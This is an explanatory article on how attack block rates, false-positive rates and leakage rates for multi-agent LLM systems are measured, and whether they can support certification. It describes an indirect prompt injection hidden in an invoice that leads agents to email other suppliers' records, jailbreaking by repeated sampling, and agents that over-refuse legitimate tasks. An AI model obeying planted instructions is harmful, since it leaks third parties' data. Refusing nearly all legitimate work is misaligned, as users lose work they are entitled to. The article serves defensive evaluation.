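# Can block rates, false-positive rates and leakage rates support security certification of multi-agent LLM systems?

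## What do the three ratios count, and what does a security certificate claim?

Block rates, false-positive rates and leakage rates are three ratios that developers use to sum up how well a system of AI agents withstands attack. A security certificate is a third party's statement that a named system, in a named configuration, meets stated security requirements for a stated time. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next, such as which file to open, which database to query or which message to send. A multi-agent system has at least two agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, requires that the agents be separately addressable and that their outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Agents that run on the same underlying model can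 still count as separate, but a single agent that drafts a plan and then criticises its own draft is not a multi-agent system.

Suppose a company uses four agents to process supplier invoices. An orchestrator receives each invoice and assigns work to the other three. A document reader opens the file and extracts the amount, the bank account and the due date. A database agent checks these against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and a payment agent makes the transfer and emails a confirmation. A run is one pass through this process, from the arrival of the invoice to the last action.

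Anyone who can send the company an invoice can put text in front of the document reader. Suppose one invoice contains, in white letters on a white background, a request to add the bank details of all other suppliers to the confirmation. The document reader copies the request into its summary, the database agent treats the summary as an order from the orchestrator, and the records go out by email. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent will act against its user or operator. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) calls it indirect when the text sits in a document, a search result or a tool's response, and direct when the attacker controls the user's input or the system's instructions. The paper also connects it to the confused deputy, an old problem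 in computer security in which a component with few rights gets a component with more rights to misuse them. The attacker in the example needs no access to the database agent, because the document reader passes the request along.

A guard is any component that inspects messages, data or tool calls and can block them or halt the run. The guard in *ChannelGuard* (2026) applies the same check at six points in a pipeline of agents. It scores each sentence by its similarity to a list of phrases. The guard drops the text if the score is above a threshold, passes on only the first few sentences if the score is in a band just below the threshold, and passes on everything if the score is below that band.

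### The table behind the ratios

Before the invoice system goes live, the company tests it with 600 invoices that carry an attack and 1,000 ordinary ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| Legitimate runs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In six of the 12 attack runs that got through, a protected supplier record turns up in the final output, the confirmation email. That gives

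$$\text{block rate} = \frac{588}{600} = 98\%, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%, \qquad \text{leakage rate} = \frac{6}{600} = 1\%.$$

The block rate is the share of attack runs stopped before the harmful action takes place. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate runs wrongly stopped, and the leakage rate is the share of runs in which protected information reaches somewhere it isn't allowed. The guard's miss rate, 12 out of 600, is also 2%, but it is unrelated to the false-positive rate, which comes from the other row of the table. Neither row shows how common attacks are in real use, so the company can't work out from the ratios alone how many of its alarms will be genuine.

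The leakage rate needs the most care. Its denominator here is the 600 attack runs; over all 1,600 runs, the same six leaks would give a rate of 0.4%. The unit matters even more. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) defines one rate for runs in which at least one sensitive item leaks and another for the items themselves, which it averages over runs and scenarios. If each invoice run could expose 50 supplier records and each of the six leaking runs exposed one, the rate would be 1% per run and 0.02% per item. The rate also depends on where the tester looks. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, has a separate leakage rate for each channel because data can also escape through messages between agents. The company checked only the confirmation email, so its 1% is a rate for final outputs.

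A block rate also needs a rule for what counts as stopped. Safin and colleagues tested a pipeline similar to the invoice system, with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews requests and an executor that carries them out. They count a task as blocked whenever its action does not reach execution, whichever component prevented it. When they planted a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved, no unsafe action ran, whether their authorization checks were on or off. With the checks off, the validator rejected the requests by itself. The 100% block rate in that test therefore describes the whole pipeline and is not evidence that the authorization checks work.

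The same test shows that it can be unclear which cases belong in the legitimate row. The forged approval also accompanied 36 safe tasks, and with the checks on, the pipeline blocked 49.1% of those on average. Safin and colleagues count these as false positives, but a tester who built the table only from clean invoices would miss them.

Papers on agent defences now commonly report ratios of this kind. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) report in the abstract of *Agent-Sentry* that their guard blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of benign executions, which is a false-positive rate of 4.9%. The guard protects single agents in seven domains, and the overall figures are unweighted averages of the seven agents' rates. As a result, in the overall block rate of 96.8% on the larger benchmark that the paper introduces, each of the 93 attacks on the daily-life agent counts about eleven times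 as much as each of the 1,038 attacks on the banking agent.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) likewise reports leakage next to a rate for lost work. In its tests, phishing messages were sent to agents that held synthetic passwords and account data. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 31.2% of phishing runs when the user asked it to sign in at a given link, but in only 1.8% when the user just asked it to sort an inbox. Its false-refusal rate was 6.6% on the sign-in task and 88.3% on the inbox task, so where the agent leaked less, it also left most genuine requests undone. This false-refusal rate differs slightly from the company's false-positive rate because it counts every legitimate run in which the agent submitted no form, whether or not anything refused.

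### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge (a person, a program or a model) finds to have succeeded. It can be lower than one minus the block rate, because an attack that is not blocked can still fail. In the invoice system, 12 attacks (2%) were not blocked, but only six of them put a record into the confirmation. If that was the attacker's aim, the attack success rate per attempt is 1%. The table does not show what happened in the other six runs. The database agent may have ignored the planted text, or the payment agent may have sent money to the wrong account. If diverted payments also count as success, and three of those six runs ended in one, the rate is 1.5%.

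An attack's success rate is not simply one minus the guard's block rate, because some attacks fail without a guard. In the tests of *ChannelGuard*, direct prompt injection succeeded 80% of the time on a Qwen model with no guard. The block rate of an absent guard is zero, so subtracting it from one would give a success rate of 100%.

Planted instructions that would have failed anyway also inflate a block rate. Suppose that only 100 of the company's 600 planted instructions would have led to a disclosure without the guard, and that six still did with it. The guard then prevented 94% of the disclosures, although it blocked 588 of the 600 instructions, or 98%. Sequeira and Iqbal avoid this problem by testing only injections that had already succeeded against the undefended agent. Their 94.3% is therefore harder to achieve than 94.3% of everything a tester sent, and the two figures shouldn't be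 ranked together.

Counting goals instead of attempts can change the attack success rate more than any of this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a fraction of attacks, while the published number is usually a fraction of goals, with several attempts at each. Suppose the company's 600 attack runs were ten attempts at each of 60 goals. The six disclosures give a rate of 1% per attempt. If they fell on six different goals, the rate by goal is 10%, but if they all fell on one goal, it is 1.7%.

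Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in research on jailbreaks, prompts crafted to make a model comply with a harmful request. Huang and colleagues had compared their own jailbreaking method, which had a success rate of 89%, with an older one at 31%. They drew one response per request for the older method, but for their own they drew 392 and kept the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

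Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that attack success rate was the most common security metric. Only 13 of the works compute it, and they count different events over different units, so a rate of 60% in one benchmark may not be comparable to 60% in another.

### Repeated chances

An attacker can send more than one invoice. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

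$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the invoice system, *p* is 2% if success means getting past the guard and 1% if it means getting a record into the confirmation email.

| Attempts | At least one gets past the guard (*p* = 2%) | At least one discloses a record (*p* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, and either assumption may not hold. If the guard always gives the same verdict on the same file, sending that file a hundred times amounts to one attempt. At the extreme, 12 of the company's 600 attack texts might get through every time and the other 588 never. An attacker who could only resend one text picked at random would then have a 2% chance of success, however many times they sent it. In general, the formula with the average *p* overstates the danger when chances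 differ between attacks and the attacker keeps repeating one of them. It understates the danger when the attacker learns from each refusal.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues on Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta, shows how much the spread matters. They put 100 harmful requests to the model under 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts climbed as the settings became more random. The more random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a small chance, which is enough over 49 attempts. On another set of 160 requests, repeating each one 50 times without a jailbreak succeeded at least once for 83% of them. In an earlier study of those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, with a different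 judge.

### From a test result to a certificate

"The guard stopped 588 of 600 attacks" is a test result. It describes only those 600 runs, so it stays true whatever happens later.

"The guard stops about 98% of such attacks" is an estimate, and its meaning depends on which attacks count as "such". Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates something definite only once the tester has fixed a threat model: what counts as success, the distribution the attack goals are drawn from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If the company's staff wrote the 600 invoices by varying a dozen templates, the result may hold for little beyond those templates. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmarks in general, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider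 population of similar questions. The second has a larger margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

A security claim, such as "an outsider who can only send invoices cannot obtain other suppliers' records", is a judgement about the system. A ratio can be evidence for it only if the attacks used to measure the ratio match the attacker in the claim. According to Yang and colleagues, a threat model for a multi-agent system has to state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as which property needs protection and for which party. The example claim does not cover an attacker who already controls the document reader.

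Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge such limits. Their claim excludes injections that only change what the agent writes, such as a phishing link in a summary, and ambiguous requests like "pay the bill" when several invoices are open. They add that the last of their guard's three checks won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but has the attacker's account number. For a company that pays invoices, this is surely among the first attacks to worry about. The fake invoice contains no planted instruction, so a test of 600 prompt injections would not include it, and the 98% would be no evidence about it either way.

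A certificate differs from all of these because somebody issues it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the subject, sets out the steps. Testing determines an object's characteristics according to a procedure. Reviewers then consider whether the results are adequate, and someone decides whether they demonstrate that the object fulfils specified requirements. The last step, attestation, is issuing a statement that it does. Attestation is called a declaration if the supplier issues the statement, and certification only if the issuer is a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user. The company's 98% is a test result, and without a requirement to compare it with, nobody can carry out the later steps. ISO/IEC also notes that such a statement does not, by itself, give any contractual or legal guarantee.

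Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate for an IT product must also have an unambiguous scope, which specifies the version and whether the certificate covers the whole product or only parts of it. Any product the holder sells under the certificate must be strictly identical to the one the evaluators examined. An accompanying report summarises the threats the product addresses and the assumptions about its surroundings. The certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and the regulation provides for a re-assessment when the threats have changed but the product has not. Suppliers may not assess their own products, and the certificate names the body that issued it, which can suspend or withdraw it.

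Even then the certificate is no measurement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), the law behind these rules, defines a certificate's assurance level as a basis for confidence that a product meets the requirements, and adds that the level "as such does not measure the security" of the product. (In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for that law, *The Cybersecurity Act 2*.)

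A certificate for the invoice system would have to identify the four agents, their models and instructions, and the guard with its threshold. It would have to describe the attacker, for instance an outsider who can submit up to ten invoices but cannot alter any agent's instructions. It would need an expiry date and the name of an issuer who can revoke it. It would also need a requirement, such as a ceiling on the chance that any of the ten invoices discloses a record. If each invoice has a 1% chance of disclosing a record and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, so the system would fail a 5% ceiling despite its 98% block rate.

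## What does a single ratio leave out?

Suppose a vendor offers the invoice company a new guard with a block rate of 99%, one point above the present guard. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). In their example of incoherence, the survival rate two years after a new treatment is higher than the rate three years after an old one. This does not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

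### The event behind the number

The comparison of jailbreaking methods at 89% and 31% is incoherent in this sense, because one rate is based on the best of 392 responses and the other on a single response. Testing more requests would make both estimates more precise, but they would still measure different things. The older method works through 500 versions of a text appended to the request and uses only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the older method as successful if any of 392 of those versions worked.

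The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues reached by sending each plain request 50 times is a baseline for such methods. In the earlier study of the same 160 requests, Llama 2 complied with 31% when the testers sent each one once, without a jailbreak. Most of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study scored below 60% on Llama 2, although they also had about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but there is little reason to call a jailbreak method effective if it does no better than repeating the plain request.

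Two testers can make the same attempts and still report different rates. Suppose the vendor tries ten attack templates on 100 goals, and each template succeeds on a different ten goals. The attack success rate is 100% if a goal counts as reached when any template works, but 10% if the vendor reports the rate of the best single template. Papers on jailbreaking call both rates "Top-1".

A well-defined rate can still be wrong if the test cases don't fit the definition. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Errors by the judge distort a rate in a similar way.

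Sometimes a rate counts events that are defined by a cutoff the tester chose. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), on agents that query databases, counts an attack meant to waste resources as successful if the run uses more than five times the tokens or time of an ordinary one. Runs that use 4.9 and 5.1 times as much are therefore recorded as a failure and a success, though they are nearly the same. The paper gives a reason for the cutoff and reports results for others, so readers can see how much the rate depends on it.

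A narrow definition of attack success can also make a defence look perfect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. When a filter removed the agent's email tool, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one defended episode, the agent passed the payload to the attacker's address through a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email to that address, so it recorded a successful defence. A second check, which searched for the address in any consequential action, caught the episode, which made up 2% of the total. The paper uses the case to argue for grading attacks by severity, but the wider check was enough to detect this attack without grading, since a yes-or-no rate based on it would also have been 2%.

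The company should therefore ask the vendor what the 99% measures. If the test searches only outgoing emails for bank details, it will miss any that a payment agent writes into the reference line of a transfer.

### How many halts are real attacks?

The share of stopped runs that are attacks depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the block rate and false-positive rate. In the company's test, 600 of the 1,600 invoices were malicious. With a block rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, 588 of the 608 stopped runs were attacks. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack in real use, the same rates would stop about 98 attacks and 19,998 legitimate runs in every million, so about 0.5% of stopped runs would be attacks.

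1. There are 100 attacks and 999,900 legitimate runs.
2. The guard stops 98% of the attacks, which is 98 runs.
3. It also stops 2% of the legitimate runs, which is 19,998 runs.
4. It therefore stops 20,096 runs in all, and 98 / 20,096, or about 0.5%, are real attacks.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are attacks, *b* the block rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of halts that are genuine (the precision) is

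$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Attacks among all runs | Real attacks among halted runs |
|---|---|
| 600 in 1,600 (the company's test) | 96.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 33.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The guard is the same in every row. Overlooking the first column is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the point to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small site writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine. If it detects only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the genuine share falls to 58%. If it detects every intrusion but the false-alarm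 rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The same is true of the invoice guard. Raising its block rate to 100% would leave the share of halts caused by real attacks at 0.5%, while cutting its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half.

The effect of low precision depends on what happens to halted invoices. If the system returns them to the sender, the attacks stay halted and the only harm is that 2% of honest suppliers have to resubmit. But if a person reviews each one, the company's reviewer would see about 204 false alarms for every real attack. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and other plants suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. If the reviewer began releasing invoices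 out of habit and let through half of the halted attacks, the block rate of the whole system would be 49%.

The true rate of attacks is harder to establish. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrasings, which confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. A keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, so the true number must be higher. But many of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content or expose bots, not to steal data. The pages also belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent that often reads one of those sites would encounter planted instructions far more often. The study supports the assumption that attacks are rare on the open web, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in an invoice inbox, which attackers can target whenever they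 like. A single campaign could raise the rate there from one in 10,000 to one in 100 for a week.

Most tests use far more attacks than this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied the share. Abbasi et al. also tested several detectors themselves. One of these scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless run 87.9% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts would be genuine.

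The kind of harmless run affected precision about as much as the attack rate did. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were hard. The same problem applies to the company's 1,000 clean invoices. An honest supplier who writes "please note our new bank details" is also giving an instruction, and the 2% false-positive rate is a poor guide to how often such invoices would be flagged unless the test included enough of them.

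Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a model check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. With Llama 3.3, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. It catches slightly fewer attacks with Sonnet, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision is 32.0%, compared with 9.6% with Llama.

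Other recent papers also report that a detector's scores can depend on how common attacks are among its inputs. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector has a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten is an injection, 43.1% when it is one in 100 and 7.0% when it is one in 1,000. In the main test set of *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the inputs are attacks, so a program that flagged everything would be right 88.2% of the time. The paper attributes its detectors' high scores on a precision-based measure partly to this mix. With their false-positive rate limited to 1%, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks.

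*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) likewise reports how many attacks detectors catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, because an agent that screens every tool output sees far more harmless outputs than injected ones. This is a stricter test than most, but if one output in 10,000 contains an attack, even a detector that caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate would be right in only about 1% of its alarms. The paper also gives the share of tasks in which a detector wrongly flags at least one output, which can differ widely from the rate per output. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of outputs, independently of each other, and a task involves 20 outputs, it wrongly flags about 18% of tasks.

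### Harm and averages

Axelsson acknowledges that the base-rate calculation treats all intrusions alike, and leakage rates usually treat all leaks alike. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed and colleagues count a phishing run as a leak if the agent submits at least one item of account data. Some of their fake login pages lead to a second page that asks for identity and financial details, and agents that had given away a password also filled in that page. Such a run counts the same as one that discloses only a password. By the same rule, if the invoice company treats everything in its supplier files as protected, a leaked greeting from an old email adds as much to its leakage rate as a leaked password.

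One remedy is to weight each case by its consequences. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), on attacks that alter an agent's stored memory, scores an attack by the extra loss it causes over a set of queries:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{\sum_q w_q \,(L_q^{\text{attacked}} - L_q^{\text{clean}})}{\sum_q w_q}.$$

Here $L_q$ is the loss on query *q*, with or without the attack, and $w_q$ is that query's weight. One version doubles the weight of queries that involve money, external tools or irreversible actions. With those weights, the paper's own attack scored 0.614 in one setting, and the strongest older attack scored 0.026. In another setting, the scores were 0.372 and 0.244. The paper also multiplied its original weights by 1,000 sets of factors between 0.5 and 2 to test how much the comparison depended on the choice of weights.

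This kind of check shows whether a ranking depends on the exact weights, but it can't show that the weights are right. A factor of two is also modest, since a diverted payment may well cost the invoice company a thousand times as much as a wrong due date.

An average can also hide an attack that usually works. When the user asked Claude Sonnet 5 to sign in at a given link, it leaked data in 19.9% of the phishing runs in *CredLeakBench*, the lowest rate of the seven models tested. That figure averages eight kinds of deception with equal numbers of cases. Sonnet 5 never leaked when the address contained look-alike characters or when the browser showed a certificate warning. It leaked in 34.4% of cases when the address had the wrong ending, such as .net for .com, and in 87.5% when the connection was unencrypted. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the worst average at 76.7%, leaked in 81.2% of the unencrypted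 cases, so Sonnet 5 was no safer against an attacker who used only that method.

Sonnet 5's 19.9% average therefore depends on the benchmark giving each kind of deception an equal share of the attacks. Without the unencrypted cases, the average would be 10.3%, and if they made up half of the attacks, it would be 48.9%. The fairest figure again depends partly on severity. In the unencrypted cases, the page is at the right organisation's address, so the danger is that someone on the network reads the password in transit. In most of the other cases, the agent gives the password to an impostor.

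A high overall block rate can hide a weakness in a small subgroup of attacks. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that either follow or block the link in a message. Prompted to compare the sender's domain with the link's, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of 1,000 phishing emails. But it blocked only 30.1% of the 73 emails in which the attacker had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. Because these emails made up 7.3% of the test, even a complete failure on them could not have lowered the overall rate by more than 7.3 points.

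Averages over legitimate messages have the same weakness. The agent wrongly blocked 3.8% of the benchmark's 1,000 legitimate emails, nearly all of which had matching domains. It wrongly blocked 72% of another 100 legitimate emails whose links led to a different domain, as links to shared documents often do.

### What counts as one leak

Counting leaked records instead of leaking runs captures some of the difference in harm. If each of the company's six leaking runs exposed all 50 supplier records within reach instead of one, the per-run rate would stay at 1%, but the per-record rate would rise from 0.02% to 1%.

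The rate per record can mislead in the other direction. If each of the 600 runs exposed a single record, the rate per record would be only 2%, although an attacker would succeed every time. A scorecard that gives both rates avoids this problem, and it would also help to report the largest number of records exposed in any one run.

Neither unit captures partial disclosure. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so revealing all of it gives away log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. An agent that reveals the last two digits gives away half of that and leaves the attacker with 100 candidates, but a test that searches for the whole PIN would record no leak. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions about the PIN gives away at most one bit per answer, and 14 well-chosen questions are enough to identify it. If each question comes in a separate run, the attacker gets the PIN while the leakage rate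 stays at zero.

Ahmed and colleagues detect leaks by matching what the agent submits against the stored values. This suits login forms, where the agent normally enters a whole value. It would work poorly for messages between agents, which can paraphrase a record or pass it on in pieces. Measuring leakage in bits would cover such cases, but the tester would then have to estimate what the attacker already knew, because revealing the last two digits of a PIN gives no new information to someone who already has them.

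### Scores that combine several ratios

A buyer who sees the ratios separately still has to choose between a guard that stops more attacks and one that disturbs less legitimate work. Composite scores settle the choice by a formula. Litvak proposes one called Safetility:

$$\text{Safetility} = \text{recall}^2 \times \frac{1}{1 + (\text{FPR}/\tau)^5}, \qquad \tau = 10\%.$$

Recall is the share of phishing emails blocked, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The fraction is close to one when FPR is well below the threshold τ, falls to one half at τ and then drops steeply. At a recall of 90%, raising FPR from 5% to 20% cuts the score from 79% to 2.5%. Litvak made the penalty this severe deliberately, arguing that nobody would keep an email agent that blocks one legitimate message in five. Based on this score, Litvak considered only four of the study's 110 combinations of model and prompt attractive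 for deployment.

The invoice guard, with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, has a Safetility of 96%. If the company could tolerate only 1% false positives and set τ to 1%, the same guard would score 2.9%. Litvak says that organisations should choose τ according to their own costs, and a fraud department might well need a lower value than an email service. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same τ, and a high score means only that the guard suits an organisation whose costs justify that τ.

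Differences below the threshold also have little effect on the formula's result. If the company cut its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1%, its Safetility would rise by only 0.03 points. In real use, the change would remove 19 of every 20 false halts. With one attack in 10,000 runs, it would also raise the share of halts caused by attacks from 0.5% to 8.9%.

*AgentShield Benchmark*, a public leaderboard of seven security tools for agents, strikes a very different balance. It combines results from several categories in a weighted geometric mean, which rewards even performance. With two equally weighted categories, scores of 90 and 90 give 90, while 100 and 50 give 71. The benchmark then subtracts a penalty for blocking legitimate requests:

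$$\text{penalty} = 40 \times \text{FPR}^{1.3}.$$

A tool that blocks half of all legitimate requests loses about 16 points out of 100, and one that blocks every request loses 40. The tool in second place, a model from the company Deepset, blocked 24 of the 65 legitimate requests, passing only 63.1%. It lost 10.95 points for this and finished with 87.6. Under Litvak's formula, a false-positive rate of 37% would keep the score below 0.2%, even if the tool caught every attack.

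The category weights are also choices. Speed counts for 10% of the AgentShield score, as much as all 35 tests of attacks on multi-agent systems. The benchmark lists legitimate requests as a category worth 15%, but Deepset's 98.55 points before the penalty are possible only if the mean excludes that category. Deepset scored 63.1% on legitimate requests, so if the mean included them, it would have reached only 93.3 points even with perfect results in every other category. Readers can't detect this omission from the final score alone.

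Even a plain average depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Ahmed and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of phishing runs without a leak and the share of legitimate runs in which the agent submits a form. On the inbox task, GPT-5-mini scored 71.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.9%, although GPT-5-mini leaked in 14.1% of phishing runs and Opus in only 1.8%. Opus scored lower because it left so many legitimate requests undone. The score gives equal weight to a percentage point of leaks and a percentage point of undone tasks. This makes one leak as bad as one undone task if phishing and legitimate requests are equally common, but as bad as 9,999 undone tasks if only one request in 10,000 is phishing.

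A company that can estimate its costs does not need a general formula. Suppose a false halt costs €5 in staff time, one run in 10,000 is an attack, and the company is comparing its guard with another that blocks 90% of attacks and 0.5% of legitimate runs. The costs below are for a million runs.

| | Present guard (98%, 2%) | Other guard (90%, 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| False halts | 19,998 | 5,000 |
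| Missed attacks | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost if a missed attack costs €50,000 | €200,000 | €525,000 |
| Total cost if a missed attack costs €5,000 | €110,000 | €75,000 |
| Safetility (τ = 10%) | 96% | 81% |

The present guard is the better choice if a missed attack costs €50,000, but the other guard is better if a missed attack costs €5,000. Safetility ranks the present guard higher in both cases because its formula includes neither the cost of an attack nor its frequency.

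### What ratios are good for

The ratios are still useful. They are easy to measure on a large scale, because a program can run the tests and do most of the scoring. Litvak, an independent researcher, collected 220,000 judgements on 2,000 emails. The share of phishing emails that GPT-4o-mini let through varied from under 1% to 97%, depending only on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. One of the riskiest prompts just asked for an efficient assistant that avoids delays, which a developer might write without thinking about security.

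This makes ratios well suited to comparing versions of one system. If the company rewrites its document reader's instructions, it can run the same 1,600 invoices again. If the guard then stops 540 attacks instead of 588, something has probably gone wrong, and the company can examine the 48 additional failures one by one. The unrealistic share of attacks doesn't distort this comparison, because it is the same in both tests. The definition of success and the judge are also the same, which avoids most of the problems with comparing rates from different sources.

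The exception is a test whose contents have been used in development. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark loses its value for comparing two versions if the developers trained the later one on it. The company would make the same mistake if it added phrases from the 600 attack invoices to its guard's list of suspicious phrases. The block rate would rise, but the guard might be no better at blocking attack invoices from outside the test.

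Reporting the ratios together also shows when a system is secure only because it does little legitimate work. Axelsson notes that a detector that flags every event as an intrusion has a 100% detection rate and a 100% false-alarm rate. Real agents can come close to this. In Litvak's tests, DeepSeek v3.2 with one prompt blocked 99.8% of phishing emails and 89.7% of legitimate ones. In the inbox task of *CredLeakBench*, when users asked for caution, the five proprietary models each leaked in at most 3.1% of phishing runs, but they also submitted a form in at most 4.2% of legitimate runs. Judged by leakage rate alone, these agents would have looked like the safest in the test, even though they did almost no work.

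## How many test runs does a rate need before it supports a claim?

The invoice company's 2% miss rate comes from only 12 missed attacks out of 600. If the company tested its guard on another 600 attack invoices from the same source, the guard might miss 8 or 17, even with no change to the system. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, works directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which 12 or fewer misses in 600 runs would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more misses would have that probability:

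$$\sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{600}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{600-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=12}^{600}\binom{600}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{600-i}=0.025.$$

A computer solves these for about 3.5% and 1.0%. The same calculation for the company's other two ratios gives the following.

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12 of 600 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
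| Leakage rate | 6 of 600 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |

The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own 600 attacks and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This holds even if the attacks differ in difficulty, as long as each run uses a new attack drawn independently from the same source.

The width of the interval matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the guard is about 10% if the true miss rate is 1.0%, but 30% if the rate is 3.5%.

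### Comparing two guards

The vendor's guard with a 99% block rate would miss 6 attacks in 600. If the vendor used its own attacks, the confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 0.4% to 2.2% and overlap with the company's. A tester needs about 2,300 attacks for each guard to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

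Testing both guards on the same attacks can require far fewer test runs. Suppose the 6 attacks that the new guard misses are all among the 12 that the old one misses. The results then differ on 6 attacks, and the new guard blocks all 6. If the guards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But if the new guard misses 6 attacks that the old one blocks, the results differ on 18 attacks, of which the new guard blocks 12 and the old one blocks 6. A split at least that uneven would occur 24% of the time by chance. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *PACE* (2026), a study of access controls for tool-using agents, specifies for paired comparisons.

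*PACE* also reports technical failures, such as timeouts, as a separate rate, and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%. Even a 5% failure rate could change the miss rate more than sampling error would. If 30 of the company's 588 "stopped" runs had timed out, and all 30 attacks would otherwise have succeeded, the miss rate would be 7%, twice the upper limit of the interval.

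Official guidance gives no minimum number of attack runs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and recommends calculating whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences of interest. But it doesn't cover adversarial testing or evaluations of agents, and a test of the invoice system involves both.

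### When nothing gets through

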